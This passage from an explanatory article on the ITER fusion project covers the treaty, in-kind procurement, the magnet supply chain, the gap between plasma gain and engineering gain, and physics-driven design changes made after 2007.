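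Japan kept its 10% share of the cost but got 20% of the work and 20% of the staff posts. Europe agreed to pay, out of its own half, for Japanese components worth a tenth of all procurement. It also promised to support a Japanese director-general, to let a significant number of Council meetings take place in Japan, and to back Japan as the site for DEMO, a demonstration power plant, if that became an international project. The ITER parties' *Fifth Preparatory Meeting* (2005) records that the negotiators unanimously accepted Japan's nominee for director-general, Kaname Ikeda, then ambassador to Croatia.

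The two sides also agreed to contribute €339 million each to further fusion projects in Japan, called the Broader Approach. Japan could choose from a list that included a facility for testing reactor materials, a simulation centre, a centre for running ITER experiments remotely, a reactor design centre and a "satellite" tokamak.

Yasuo Shimomura, who led ITER's international team, told Physics Today (*Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan*, 2005) that Japan conceded because more delay would have harmed ITER and fusion research. The terms probably made conceding easier, since Japan got a large part of the industrial benefit without paying the host's half of the bill. Scientists in both candidate host countries had also worried that hosting would take money from other fields.

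### The treaty

The seven parties signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* in Paris on 21 November 2006, and it came into force on 24 October 2007. The Official Journal of the European Union published the full text.

The Council, in which all seven members are represented, must be unanimous to appoint a director-general, set the total budget, alter the cost shares, change the main management structure or admit a member. Any one member can therefore veto an increase in the total budget. On most other matters the members vote only if they fail to reach consensus. Under the draft rules of 2006, Europe has three votes during construction and each of the others has one, and a proposal needs six of the nine. Europe needs three allies to pass a proposal and one to block it. Even a majority cannot move a component from one member to another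 without the consent of the members concerned, or make decisions on French safety and licensing rules without Europe's agreement.

The treaty's rules on intellectual property distinguish between what members invent while working on ITER and what they bring with them. A member owns its new inventions but must license them free of charge to the others for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, it must offer them a licence on terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else. Older patents needed to build or run ITER also come with a free research licence. The ITER Organization may use members' trade secrets and know-how to build, run and repair the machine, but the owner need only make its "best efforts" to sell another member a licence or the finished part. Because the treaty shares inventions more fully than manufacturing skill, each government had a reason to want some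 of the difficult parts made at home.

No party could give notice of withdrawal in the treaty's first ten years, which ended in October 2017. Europe, as host, can never leave. A member that leaves still owes its contribution to construction and, if it leaves during operation, its share of decommissioning. Collecting that debt could be difficult, because disputes go to consultation and mediation, and to arbitration only if both sides agree. The treaty has no article on expelling a member.

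The treaty lasts 35 years from its entry into force, which left no room for delay because the negotiators expected ten years of construction, twenty of operation and five of deactivation. It expires in October 2042, two years before ITER is now due to achieve its main result. The Council can extend it by up to ten years, but must decide unanimously at least six years before it expires. That puts the deadline for the vote in October 2036, eight years before the main result is due.

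### How a member pays in components

Members supply most of ITER as finished parts and buildings. The ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie* puts these in-kind contributions at 90% of the total. The negotiators used the ITER Unit of Account to compare a building in France with a magnet in Japan without the effects of exchange rates, inflation and differences in wages. A thousand units (1 kIUA) equal a million US dollars of January 1989.

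The negotiators started from the 2001 design's estimated construction cost of 3,577.7 kIUA, made up of 3,020.7 for equipment, buildings and assembly, 477 for management and staff, and 80 for research. They divided the hardware into about 90 packages and allocated them until each member's total matched its share. Each member other than Europe owed 325 kIUA, mostly in hardware. About 11% of the hardware budget went into a cash fund for purchases by the ITER Organization.

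For each package, the ITER Organization and the member's Domestic Agency sign a procurement arrangement that fixes the specification, quality checks, schedule and value. The agency then invites bids, chooses a supplier and normally signs the contract. The ITER Organization helps judge the bids and monitors the work, but the supplier typically answers to the agency.

*Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (Minihane, 2012) shows how this works for an assembly that sits in an opening of the vessel and the two American plasma-measuring instruments it holds, together valued at 4.455 kIUA. When the agency reaches a milestone, it sends evidence to the ITER Organization, which has 45 days to approve or refuse credit. If it does not answer, the credit counts as approved. The agency bears the risk of loss or damage until the equipment reaches Cadarache. Ownership then passes to the ITER Organization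 after a first inspection, but the agency must still repair manufacturing faults for two years or until first plasma, whichever comes sooner.

Credit does not depend on actual cost, so members bear the ordinary overruns on their own packages, and the ITER Organization does not need to know what a part really cost. The United States, for example, gets 4.455 kIUA for these instruments even if they cost twice their estimated value, but it must cover the difference. It keeps the saving if they cost less. An agency that cannot deliver must agree on a recovery plan or pay the ITER Organization's actual costs of buying the item, including administration.

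Design changes are harder to settle. The ITER Organization values each change in units of account, and the members have to balance the effects over time or agree on compensation in the Council. Under the draft financial rules, a member seeking relief for a costly change had to prove the extra cost and show that it could not absorb that cost. As an exception, Europe agreed to pay for material cost increases caused by significant changes in French rules after the licence application.

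Governments had reasons to prefer this system to a common fund. The money went to domestic companies, which kept the skills and could use them in a national fusion programme. Cash would have gone to a foreign site, and other members' companies might have won the contracts. The site bargain best shows how much this mattered, since Japan's compensation included twice as much work for the same contribution. Members also avoided much of the exchange-rate risk of paying in euros, although they took on the risk of rising prices at home.

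### The magnets

The system was most elaborate for the magnets. All the members except India took part, and the hardware was worth 802 kIUA, more than a quarter of the total. The 2006 allocation, as the European Commission published it, divided the work as follows.

| Package | Value (kIUA) | Members responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Toroidal field conductor | 215 | Japan 25%; Europe, Russia and South Korea 20% each; United States 8%; China 7% |
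| Toroidal field windings | 167.5 | Europe and Japan |
| Toroidal field coil structures | 99.1 | Japan, with a small part for Europe |
| Central solenoid conductor | 90 | Japan |
| Central solenoid coils | 39.6 | United States |
| Poloidal field conductor | 74.3 | China 69%, Russia 18%, Europe 13% |
| Poloidal field coils | 47.2 | Europe and Russia |
| Supports, correction coils and feeders | 51.6 | China |
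| Feeder sensors | 18.1 | cash fund |

The conductor, the superconducting cable from which the coils are wound, accounted for almost half of the value. The poloidal field and correction coils use niobium-titanium. The toroidal field coils and the central solenoid work in stronger fields, up to about 13 tesla, and need niobium-tin. World production of niobium-tin strand was about 15 tonnes a year before ITER, according to Barabaschi, and the project needed almost 700 tonnes, or about 47 years of production at that rate.

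Six Domestic Agencies ordered the strand from nine suppliers, who delivered it over about eight years at up to 100 tonnes a year. Another 13 suppliers, with more than 30 subcontractors, twisted the strand into cables and enclosed them in metal jackets. The members produced 299 lengths of conductor and shipped them to coil makers on three continents.

Six members made conductor for the toroidal field coils, and Europe and Japan wound it. Japan was also responsible for making the heavy structures around the windings, including those for the European coils. At Cadarache, the ITER Organization joins two finished coils to a vessel sector and a thermal shield from other suppliers. The central solenoid took a simpler route, with Japan making the conductor and the United States winding it.

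Each agency organized its magnet purchases differently. Europe split production of its ten toroidal field coils into three phases and gave each phase to a different group of companies. Japan hired two suppliers for its nine, and each managed the whole process. One American supplier built the solenoid's six modules and a spare. Russia made one poloidal field coil and Europe was responsible for five, one of which it ordered from China. Some of the others were too wide for public roads, so Europe built a factory for them at Cadarache. Production of all the magnets took about 17 years and ended in 2025.

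### A supply chain and its price

By spreading its orders for a difficult superconductor, ITER created an industry that had hardly existed before. Six members gained suppliers, and the project did not depend on any one of them. A central buyer with enough cash could also have ordered from several companies, but payment in kind gave governments a reason to pay for factories and training at home, and to keep paying when costs rose. It is uncertain whether the new capacity will last now that ITER's orders are complete.

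Dividing the components among members duplicated work. Europe and Japan each had to equip and qualify a production line for the same toroidal field coil. Bernard Bigot, who became director-general in March 2015, described a worse case in *Nature* that year. Europe was to make seven of the nine vacuum vessel sectors and South Korea two, using different manufacturing methods and tolerances. Both had to build mock-ups to prove their methods, and the ITER Organization then had to fit the sectors together. Changes to one component affected others and led to long exchanges between the ITER Organization, the agencies and their suppliers. These exchanges had already cost tens of millions of euros.

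The negotiators had foreseen some of this and wrote that the ITER Organization should itself buy packages that needed strong design integration, and that some shared packages important for safety should have a prime contractor or a consortium. But each package the organization bought centrally was one fewer that a member could give to its own industry.

The director-general was responsible for the whole machine but did not control most of the contracts. The ITER Organization could withhold credit, but it could take over a purchase only if the agency agreed or a recovery plan had failed. Its deputy directors-general each ran a department and also officially represented their governments. A late part could also hold up other members. According to Bigot, the large coil factory at Cadarache had stood idle since December 2011 because contracts for its tools were late. An outside management assessment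 criticised the decision-making in 2013, and Bigot agreed to become director-general on condition that he had authority over the whole project.

Another weakness was the reserve, which came from India's accession. It was only a tenth of the construction value, and the director-general could not spend it without the Council's approval. Bigot thought a project like this needed a reserve of about 20% of its fabrication costs and called it "naive" not to have set one up much earlier.

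Bigot concluded that the disadvantages of split procurement outweighed its benefits. As a new director-general asking for more power, he had reason to stress the failures, and Barabaschi, reporting on finished magnets ten years later, had reason to stress the success. They were also describing different kinds of component. Suppliers can make conductor to a common specification and test it before it goes to the next factory, so using nine of them gives some protection if one fails. Vessel sectors have to fit one another, and a mismatch may not become a serious problem until they reach the assembly hall, as happened at ITER, where faulty joints took years to repair. Dividing the work probably did the least harm where each piece could be tested separately, but the members had allocated it mainly by value, industrial capacity and national preference.

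## What "ten times the power" means: plasma gain and engineering gain

For years, the project used two numbers to describe what its members were paying for. On its website, ITER (2017) promised "500 MW of power from an input of 50 MW", and Reporterre (2021), a French environmental news site, found the same claim on a visitors' panel at Cadarache. The 50 megawatts is heat delivered to the plasma, and the 500 is fusion power, which will warm cooling water and escape to the air through cooling towers. Neither number refers to electricity, though most readers would take the claim to mean that ITER will draw 50 megawatts from the grid and give back ten times as much.

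### The electricity behind the slogan

The heating systems lose most of the electricity they take in. Hartmut Zohm, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, expects them to need about 150 megawatts from the grid to deliver 50 to the plasma. He adds 80 megawatts for the magnets and about 100 for the rest of the site, for a total of 330. Zohm gave these figures to Steven Krivit, an American journalist who runs the website New Energy Times. *The ITER Power Amplification Myth* (Krivit, 2017) also reports estimates of about 300 megawatts from Steven Cowley, a former head of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and Daniel Jassby, a retired Princeton fusion physicist.

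The project's own documents are consistent with these estimates. ITER's *Power supply* page gives the site's demand as 110 megawatts, rising to as much as 620 for peaks of 30 seconds. Cooling water and the cryogenics that keep the magnets near absolute zero take about 80% of the steady supply. According to US ITER's *Steady State Electrical Network* (2026), a separate system feeds the magnets and heaters, so Zohm's three items do not overlap. The 620-megawatt peak overstates the demand during a burning plasma, because starting a pulse takes more power than sustaining it. Jassby expects about 400 megawatts during start-up and 300 once fusion is under way. These loads are large enough that the French grid operator can ask ITER to delay a pulse during a cold spell, according to ITER's *The balance of power*.

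### Engineering gain

Engineering gain is the electric power a plant could generate divided by the electric power it consumes to run:

$$G = \frac{\eta_{\text{th}}\,(P_{\text{fus}} + P_{\text{ext}})}{P_{\text{ext}}/\eta_{\text{heat}} + P_{\text{aux}}}$$

P_fus is the fusion power and P_ext the heating power that reaches the plasma. η_th is the share of heat that turbines convert into electricity, η_heat is the share of their electricity that the heating systems deliver to the plasma, and P_aux is the load of everything else. The external heating also appears on the top line because it leaves the plasma as heat, which turbines could use. A plant breaks even at a gain of 1. (Wurzel and Hsu count only the surplus electricity, so their engineering gain is lower by 1 and breaks even at zero.)

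ITER has no turbines, but the formula shows what would happen if it did. With Zohm's loads and the 40% conversion that Wurzel and Hsu assume for a standard steam cycle,

$$G = \frac{0.4 \times (500 + 50)}{150 + 180} = \frac{220}{330} \approx 0.67$$

The plant would fall 110 megawatts short of powering itself, even during a pulse that met the headline goal. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

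| Assumptions | Electricity used (MW) | Electricity generated (MW) | Engineering gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zohm's loads, 40% conversion | 330 | 220 | 0.67 |
| Zohm's loads, 33% conversion | 330 | 183 | 0.56 |
| Zohm's loads, 40% conversion, plasma gain of 5 | 330 | 120 | 0.36 |
| Zohm's loads, 40% conversion, averaged over a 30-minute cycle | 154 | 51 | 0.33 |
| Estimate on the JT-60SA website | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |

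The most favourable estimate comes from the website of JT-60SA, the "satellite" tokamak in Japan, and Krivit (2018) reproduces it in *ITER Power Values*. The estimate adds 20% to the fusion power to account for heat from nuclear reactions in the surrounding materials, and puts total consumption at 200 megawatts, which makes ITER "a zero (net) power reactor". Both assumptions look generous. Wurzel and Hsu put the extra heat at about 15% with a tritium-breeding blanket, which ITER will have only in a few test modules. At the 40% heating efficiency given on the same website, the heaters would use 125 megawatts, leaving 75 for everything else, less than the 110 that ITER gives as the site's minimum.

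The website also describes a cycle with 7 minutes of fusion in every 30. Between pulses the site would still use about 100 megawatts and generate nothing, which is why the average over a cycle is so low. A real conversion would probably do worse than any of these figures, because ITER's designers chose low-temperature cooling water to simplify safety and licensing, and cooler water is a poorer source of steam.

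ITER does better on what Wurzel and Hsu call wall-plug gain, the fusion power divided by the electricity drawn from the grid. They compare reaching a value of 1 to the Wright brothers' first flight. ITER would reach 1.5 if it produced 500 megawatts of fusion power while drawing 330 megawatts of electricity. If poor confinement cut the plasma gain to 5, the wall-plug gain would be about 0.8.

### How much plasma gain a power plant needs

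Turning the formula around gives the plasma gain that a plant needs for a chosen engineering gain:

$$Q = \frac{G}{\eta_{\text{th}}}\left(\frac{1}{\eta_{\text{heat}}} + \frac{P_{\text{aux}}}{P_{\text{ext}}}\right) - 1$$

If ITER had turbines, it would need a Q of 15.5 to break even, or 775 megawatts of fusion power from the same 50 megawatts of heating. A plant that only breaks even has no electricity to sell, however. Wurzel and Hsu suggest that Q multiplied by the heating efficiency should be at least 10, which corresponds to generating about four times the electricity the plant uses. With a heating efficiency of 50%, that means a Q of at least 20.

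Their rule has no separate term for pumps, cryogenics and other loads, and adding one raises the requirement. Suppose a plant needs 100 megawatts of plasma heating at 50% efficiency and has the same 180 megawatts of other loads as ITER. It needs a Q of 18 to generate twice the power it uses, and 37 to generate four times the power it uses. A reasonable target is therefore between 20 and 40, two to four times ITER's goal.

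Better heating systems would help almost as much as better plasmas. *Beyond ITER* (2013) puts the efficiency of present neutral-beam injectors at 20 to 30% and argues that a power plant needs 40 to 55%. It considers plants that run continuously, which can't turn their heaters down once the plasma is hot because beams or waves, not a solenoid, have to drive the plasma current. If the heating efficiency in the example above were 25%, the Q needed for a fourfold return would rise from 37 to 57.

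A large margin also matters commercially. The magnets, pumps and current drive need roughly the same power whatever the plant's output, so a plant that uses half its rated output to run itself has nothing left to sell at half power (*Plant efficiency*, 2021).

### The same accounts for JET

The most quoted result in magnetic fusion is JET's 1997 pulse, which produced 16 megawatts of fusion power. ITER usually divides this by 24 megawatts of heating to give a plasma gain of 0.67. Wurzel and Hsu count 26 megawatts entering the vessel and get 0.62 or 0.63, depending on the pulse. JET's later records were for total energy, at a lower plasma gain.

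| JET pulse | Fusion energy (MJ) | Fusion power (MW) | Heating power (MW) | Plasma gain Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1997 | 14 | 16 | 26 | 0.63 |
| 21 December 2021 | 59 | 10 | 31 | 0.33 |
| 3 October 2023 | 69 | 13 | 35 | 0.37 |

The 1997 pulse released less energy than one second at JET's peak power would produce. Another pulse that year held a lower power for longer and released 22.7 megajoules, an energy record that stood until 2021, according to EPFL's *JET Tokamak's Latest Fusion Energy Record*. The 2023 pulse lasted about five seconds and used 0.2 milligrams of fuel, the UKAEA reported. Wurzel and Hsu note that the last two campaigns aimed to develop long pulses and operating methods for ITER, not to set records for gain. Their lower gains were therefore not a step backwards.

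None of these pulses came close to breaking even in electricity. JET's operators told Krivit that the machine drew at least 700 megawatts, much of it for copper magnets, which have electrical resistance, unlike ITER's superconducting ones. The 1997 fusion power was about 2% of the electrical power supplied. If 40% of the fusion and heating power could have been converted to electricity, the engineering gain would have been 0.024, and most of that output would have come from the heating power. If JET drew the same power in 2023, it used about 3,500 megajoules of electricity to produce the record 69 megajoules of fusion energy.

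ITER would improve on JET's engineering gain nearly thirtyfold, compared with a sixteenfold improvement in plasma gain. So the wording Krivit attacked hid one of the better arguments for the project, which is that superconducting magnets remove much of the electricity use that made JET hopeless as a model for a power plant.

### The dispute over wording

Krivit had made the mistake himself in 2004, when he wrote that JET had generated 60% of the power it consumed. He learned only later that the figure left out most of the electricity JET used. He then found the same error in the coverage of ITER. *Nature* wrote in 2016 that ITER would produce about 500 megawatts of electricity, and the *New York Times* wrote in 2017 that it would produce "about 10 times more power than it consumes".

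This claim came from official sources, not journalists. Krivit's *Public Communications by Fusion Representatives* lists many dated official statements. In 2009 Norbert Holtkamp, then ITER's second-in-command, promised "at least 10 times more power than we need to operate ITER". According to ITER's website in 2010, the project would deliver "ten times the power it consumes". In 2016 Bernard Bigot told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that 500 megawatts would come out of "the 50 megawatt we will put in". Until at least December 2017, the website of South Korea's Domestic Agency described a plant producing 500 megawatts of electricity.

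Krivit wrote to Bigot about the website in May 2017 and got no reply. He published his main article on 6 October, and a month later the ITER Organization began to change its pages. On 5 November the page of facts for the press still described 500 megawatts of output as "10 times the amount of energy put in". The next day it gave the input as 50 megawatts "injected into the tokamak via the systems that heat the plasma". The organization changed other pages over the next few months. In 2018 the head of Europe's Domestic Agency, Johannes Schwemmer, wrote that the tenfold gain should be linked "only to the plasma".

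ITER's *FAQs* now distinguish plasma breakeven from engineering breakeven and state that ITER will not produce electricity. The corrected text still contains a small error. It refers to 50 megawatts "injected in the systems that heat the plasma", but those systems will take in about 150 megawatts and deliver 50 to the plasma.

The ITER Organization's spokesman, Laban Coblentz, replied to Krivit that the gain of the whole reactor was "completely irrelevant to the success of ITER". This is nearly right as a statement about the experiment, because physicists want to study self-heating, which depends on plasma gain. Replacing a wasteful beam injector with an efficient one would raise the engineering gain, but physicists would learn nothing new about the plasma. Krivit (2023) accepts part of this, writing in *ITER's net loss* that nobody designed ITER to provide net electricity and that the fault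 lay in how the organization described it.

Coblentz's answer does not address that fault, because the public statements were about power production. Saying that a machine makes ten times the power it consumes misleads readers about how close fusion is to supplying electricity, whatever the machine is for.

### Which statements misled

ITER's technical goal was described accurately from the start. As Krivit acknowledges, the 2001 design report specified 500 megawatts of fusion power with the "injection of 50 MW of auxiliary power", and a German parliamentary hearing was told that year that ITER would consume about 300 megawatts. Governments that studied the design therefore had the correct description before they signed the treaty. The phrase "500 megawatts of fusion power" is also fair, though it leaves a lot out. New Energy Times' *ITER True and False* would replace it with "a fusion plasma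 of 500 MW", which is hardly any clearer to a newcomer.

Claims that ITER would produce ten times the power it consumes or needs to operate, or that it would produce 500 megawatts of electricity, were false. The old website wording, "500 MW of power from an input of 50 MW", was defensible among physicists but misleading to almost everyone else.

Some statements misled by what they left out. In a 2020 text published by SciTechDaily, ITER said the machine's heat would translate to about 200 megawatts of electricity, "enough for about 200,000 homes". The conversion is correct, but the plant would itself need all of that electricity and roughly 100 megawatts more. The 2012 European fusion roadmap, quoted in Krivit (2019), compared ITER's 500 megawatts with the capacity of a medium-size power plant. Power plants are normally rated by their electrical output, but ITER's 500 megawatts are heat.

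Krivit (2017) went too far in calling the project "a hoax of nuclear proportion". The power claim looks more like a convenient simplification that nobody corrected than a plan to deceive, since two of ITER's own press chiefs seem to have been confused about it. Neil Calder, the spokesman from 2008 to 2010, told Krivit that senior staff had told him the reactor would consume 50 megawatts. Michel Claessens, a later head of communications, had not known that the 50 megawatts was heat.

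That excuse is weaker for statements made after 2017. In October 2021 Bigot told a French Senate committee that ITER's "efficiency" would be between three and five once compressors and other systems were included. Even if this meant heat out divided by electricity in, the whole site would have to run on 100 to 167 megawatts, but the plasma heating alone needs about 150. A week later, *ITER Organization Concedes Reactor Is Not Designed for Net Power Production* (Krivit, 2021) reported that the organization had confirmed the opposite to the French weekly *Le Canard enchaîné*.

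## 2007 to 2013: physics findings that changed the design after the treaty was signed

The treaty divided up a machine whose design had hardly changed for five years. *The Status of ITER; the ITER Design Review* (Janeschitz, 2007) reports that the engineers recorded about 35 larger design changes between 2001 and 2005 but could not adopt them because no body existed to approve them. Another 200 known problems remained unsolved. *Magnets Systems Including Vessel Coils* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that the partners had no formal agreement in those years, so all research for ITER was voluntary. The team submitted an updated design in 2004, but the parties never formally accepted it and kept negotiating over the 2001 design and cost estimate.

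The Council asked for a design review at its first meeting after the signing. More than 150 experts in eight groups worked on it from December 2006 to November 2007, and the members' specialists added about 250 problems to the existing 200. The groups dealt first with anything that affected the vessel, the magnets or the buildings, since these take longest to make. *The ITER design* (Griffith, 2007) reports that they had to stay within the agreed cost, scope and schedule, and could depart from the 2001 design only where absolutely necessary. They still proposed 14 major changes. Janeschitz, who coordinated the review, put the total cost of its changes at €100 million to €200 million, or 2 to 4% of the 2001 estimate.

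The members knew about many of the gaps when they signed. *Progress in Physics Basis*, a talk from the years of negotiation, lists disruptions and the contact between plasma and wall among the areas that needed much more work, but edge bursts among the areas of good progress. The members probably went ahead because they had calculated their shares from the 2001 design, so changing it would have meant renegotiating those shares. Waiting would not have answered every question either, since no existing tokamak could reproduce ITER's current or stored energy.

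The design had little performance to spare. Hawryluk, Campbell and colleagues calculated in *Principal physics developments evaluated in the ITER design review* (2009) that running with 10% less magnetic field and current would cut the plasma gain from 10 to about 6. ITER therefore has to run routinely at its full design field and current, which Janeschitz noted was not standard practice on existing machines.

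### Edge bursts and the coils to suppress them

The pedestal, the steep layer at the plasma's edge, will hold about 100 megajoules in ITER. Measurements on existing tokamaks suggested that one edge burst (ELM) could release a fifth of that energy. The measurements varied widely. Bursts took 25% of the pedestal's energy in some JET plasmas, but only 2 to 3% on JT-60U, a large Japanese tokamak, when the plasma's edge rotated against the current. The plasmas with these smaller bursts also held their heat less well.

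A burst hits about two square metres of the divertor in roughly a millisecond. Hawryluk and colleagues compared the expected load with laboratory tests on tungsten.

| | Energy per burst | Energy per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled burst in ITER | 20 MJ | 10 MJ |
| Tungsten starts to melt | about 2 MJ | 1 MJ |
| Limit chosen to avoid cracking and erosion | 1 MJ | 0.5 MJ |

The bursts therefore had to be about 20 times smaller. If they still carried the same total energy, they would come 20 times as often. A run of 1,000 full-power pulses would then include ten million bursts of 1 megajoule each, or about 25 a second. Nobody knew whether tungsten would survive that many bursts, and samples had already cracked in tests. *Physics basis for the first ITER tungsten divertor* (2019) concluded that fatigue from many bursts too weak to melt the metal would probably set the ultimate limit.

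Pellets of frozen fuel can trigger smaller, more frequent bursts. On ASDEX Upgrade, DIII-D and JET, they cut the energy per burst by 40%. However, ITER would need 20 to 40 pellets a second, and on ASDEX Upgrade confinement fell slowly as the burst frequency rose. If the same trend held in ITER, a twentyfold increase in frequency would reduce the confinement time by about 40%. The gain would then be between 2 and 3, based on the relation between confinement and gain in the section on the 2001 design.

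Experimenters on DIII-D eliminated the large bursts. They used two rows of small coils inside the vessel, one above its middle and one below, to add a weak magnetic field whose pattern repeats three times around the ring. Where this pattern lines up with the twist of the plasma's own field lines, it tangles the lines near the edge. Heat and particles then leak out steadily, so the pressure no longer builds up enough to cause a burst. The method worked in plasmas with ITER's shape and with collisions at the edge as rare as those expected in ITER. Confinement stayed at the value ITER's confinement formula predicts.

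With the coils in their usual arrangement, the bursts disappeared only when a field line circled the ring 3.2 to 3.8 times for each loop the short way round. Outside that range they shrank but continued. Two smaller tokamaks, MAST in England and NSTX at Princeton, failed to suppress bursts with a single row of more distant coils, although their fields met the criterion derived from DIII-D. The added field also lowered the plasma's density, and the fuel pellets that could restore it sometimes set off new bursts. At the time of the review, full suppression had been shown on only one machine. ASDEX Upgrade has since achieved it, and *Experimental conditions to suppress edge localised modes by magnetic perturbations* (2018) also cites work on KSTAR in South Korea and EAST in China.

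The review's physics group proposed 36 coils for ITER. Janeschitz suggested placing them between the two shells of the vacuum vessel, which would have delayed the vessel by about six months. The engineers eventually settled on 27, fixed to the vessel's inner surface behind the blanket modules. Encheva (2014) describes three rows of nine, each coil a rectangular frame with six turns of water-cooled copper. The three rows let operators adjust the field's pattern to the plasma. This mattered because physicists still disagreed about why the method had worked on some machines and failed on others.

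More recent modelling has changed the preferred pattern. *Recent advances in the ITER divertor physics basis* (Pitts, 2025) reports that a field repeating four times around the ring spreads the escaping heat over a narrower area than one repeating three times, and keeps it closer to where the divertor is designed to receive it. This makes the exhaust easier to cool before it reaches the metal. Operators plan to test burst control in a short deuterium campaign before they use tritium.

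### Keeping the plasma in place

ITER's plasma is taller than it is wide. This shape improves confinement but lets the plasma slide up or down into the wall, so a control system must detect each movement and push back. The original system relied on the superconducting coils outside the vessel. They act slowly because a changing magnetic field induces opposing currents in the thick steel wall.

Experiments on ASDEX Upgrade, DIII-D, JET and Alcator C-Mod, a compact machine at MIT, showed that the plasma would be harder to control than the designers had assumed. Control gets harder as the internal inductance rises, which happens when the current concentrates in the middle of the plasma. The designers had allowed for values from 0.7 to 1.0, but the experiments pointed to a range from 0.6 to 1.2. Calculations showed that the original system could recover from a sudden shift of at most 2% of the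 plasma's minor radius, or 4 centimetres. Existing tokamaks need to recover from shifts of at least 5% for reliable control and 10% for a comfortable margin.

The engineers added two ring-shaped copper coils inside the vessel, one high and one low, to bring ITER to at least 5%. Mitchell writes that the project had discussed coils inside the vessel even before 2001 but adopted them only in 2011, when it had become obvious that coils outside a fully welded vessel could not control the plasma.

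Low inductance caused a different problem, because some of the outer coils reached their limits. The experts wanted a stronger superconductor in one coil and extra turns in two others, for about €8.4 million. The ITER Organization at first refused and proposed cooling the coils further, to 3.8 degrees above absolute zero, but the designers had meant to keep that extra cooling in reserve in case a coil failed. ITER's scientific advisers asked for another look, and by 2009 the design included both the colder operation and extra turns in two coils, one of which also moved closer to the plasma.

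A third finding was that ripple in the main field can reduce confinement. The ripple arises because the field is slightly stronger beneath each of the 18 toroidal coils than between them. On JT-60U, magnetic steel inserts reduced it from about 1.7% to 1%, and the confinement time rose by about 15%. When JET's operators deliberately increased the ripple, they lost up to 20% of the confinement at low density, and some harm was already visible at a ripple of 0.3%. A 20% loss would halve ITER's gain. The project already planned steel inserts between the vessel's two walls and set out to reduce the ripple as far as it reasonably could.

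### Disruptions and shattered pellets

A disruption has two main stages. In the thermal quench, the plasma loses most of its heat to the walls within a few milliseconds. In the current quench, the current collapses over the next few tens of milliseconds because the cold plasma that remains conducts poorly. The falling current induces a strong electric field around the ring. If the field accelerates electrons faster than collisions slow them down, they become runaway electrons. These knock other electrons up to high speed, and the resulting beam can carry a large part of the original current.

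Data from JET raised the estimate of the mechanical forces on the vessel. When a plasma drifts into the wall, it can bend into a kink and share current with the vessel, which pushes the vessel sideways. JET had recorded a larger sideways force than any other machine. Hawryluk and colleagues report that the project raised the peak horizontal load in its specification from 25 to 50 meganewtons and the downward load from 75 to 108. The new downward load equals the weight of about 11,000 tonnes, nearly half that of the whole machine. Engineers reinforced the joints between the vessel and its lower ports.

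Runaway electrons were harder to deal with. A beam of them carrying more than 5 million amperes would damage the beryllium tiles then planned for the wall. The proposed defence was to inject enough gas before the current collapsed that frequent collisions would stop the electrons from accelerating. ITER was estimated to need up to 500,000 pascal cubic metres of helium, which is about 0.8 kilograms if measured at room temperature. The plasma would contain less than half a gram of fuel, and the pumps would need three to four hours to remove the helium. Existing machines needed far less gas to avoid runaways, perhaps because runaways form differently at their lower currents. Hawryluk and colleagues thought that only ITER's own early experiments might settle the matter.

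The project took a long time to choose a system. In October 2013 its advisers called for rapid development and adequate resources. ITER's *Annual Report 2013* still lists both gas and shattered pellets as candidates. According to *Main Design Points and Design Iterations* (Spears, Chiocchio and colleagues, 2026), the system entered the technical design in 2018, when the project also gave up the option of an additional radio-wave heating system.

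The present design has 27 injectors in six ports. Each fires a pellet 28.5 millimetres across, made of hydrogen, neon or a mixture of the two, which breaks into fragments before it enters the plasma. Neon protects the divertor by radiating heat in all directions, while hydrogen raises the plasma's density. The design passed its final review in 2024, and experimenters have tested the method on eight tokamaks in the member countries.

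Barabaschi reports several limits from this work. Some processes in the plasma stop the fragments from penetrating as deeply as intended, although adding a little neon to the hydrogen pellets helps. If a runaway beam forms anyway, operators hope to make it break up over a wide area of wall instead of striking one spot, but this works only below a certain gas pressure. The gas that propels a pellet can also arrive before the fragments and cool the edge of the plasma, starting the thermal quench too early, so engineers are developing a muzzle brake to hold the gas back.

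The most awkward problem is that the neon that spreads the heat also makes runaway electrons more likely. The planned tungsten wall eases this problem because it withstands more heat and needs less neon. Applying the test results to ITER still requires a large extrapolation, because the multiplication of runaway electrons grows very quickly with the plasma current, and ITER's current will be several times that of any tokamak now running.

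### How wide is the heat channel?

Heat that leaves the plasma flows along field lines to the divertor in a thin layer. Physicists define the layer's width at the outer edge of the plasma, halfway up. Physicist Thomas Eich and colleagues measured it on six tokamaks and published the combined results in 2013. The width was almost inversely proportional to the poloidal field, the part of the magnetic field that loops the short way round the plasma, and did not grow with the size of the machine. For ITER at full current, the resulting formula gives a width of about 1 millimetre.

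At that width, 100 megawatts would leave the plasma through a ring of only 0.05 square metres. The magnetic field and the shallow angle of the targets spread the heat over a larger area, but the load would still exceed the 10 megawatts per square metre that the divertor can take in steady operation. Operators therefore have to inject neon or a similar gas to radiate much of the power away before it reaches the targets. ITER already planned to do this, but a narrow channel makes it harder.

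The simulations used to design the divertor give a wider channel, about 3.4 millimetres with a variation of half a millimetre, according to slides from ITER (2019). But users of these simulations have to specify how fast heat leaks across the field lines, so the width depends partly on that assumption.

More detailed turbulence simulations predict an even wider channel. In *A New Predictive Scaling Formula for ITER's Divertor Heat-Load Width*, Chang, Ku and colleagues combined such simulations with machine learning to revise Eich's formula. Their results match his formula on existing tokamaks but give a channel about six times wider for ITER, where they expect a different kind of turbulence to spread the heat at the edge. If they are right, ITER's exhaust will be much easier to handle. No tokamak has yet run in conditions where the two predictions differ this much, and divertor simulations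 presented in 2026 still used a width of about 3.5 millimetres.

The ITER Organization has not relied on the favourable case. *The first ITER tungsten divertor* (2019) lists very narrow channels among the effects that limit the divertor's operating range. Pitts expects that even the deuterium plasmas of the first campaign will probably need an injected gas, although at most about 40 megawatts will cross the edge.

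### Tungsten from the first day

The project originally planned to use two divertors. The first would have carbon where the heat is most intense. Carbon does not melt, so operators could make mistakes while they learned to control bursts and disruptions. But eroded carbon settles elsewhere in the vessel and traps tritium, which is radioactive and scarce, and nobody had a routine way to remove the deposits. The 2007 review therefore ruled out carbon in the tritium phase, which meant replacing the whole divertor with a tungsten one before that phase began.

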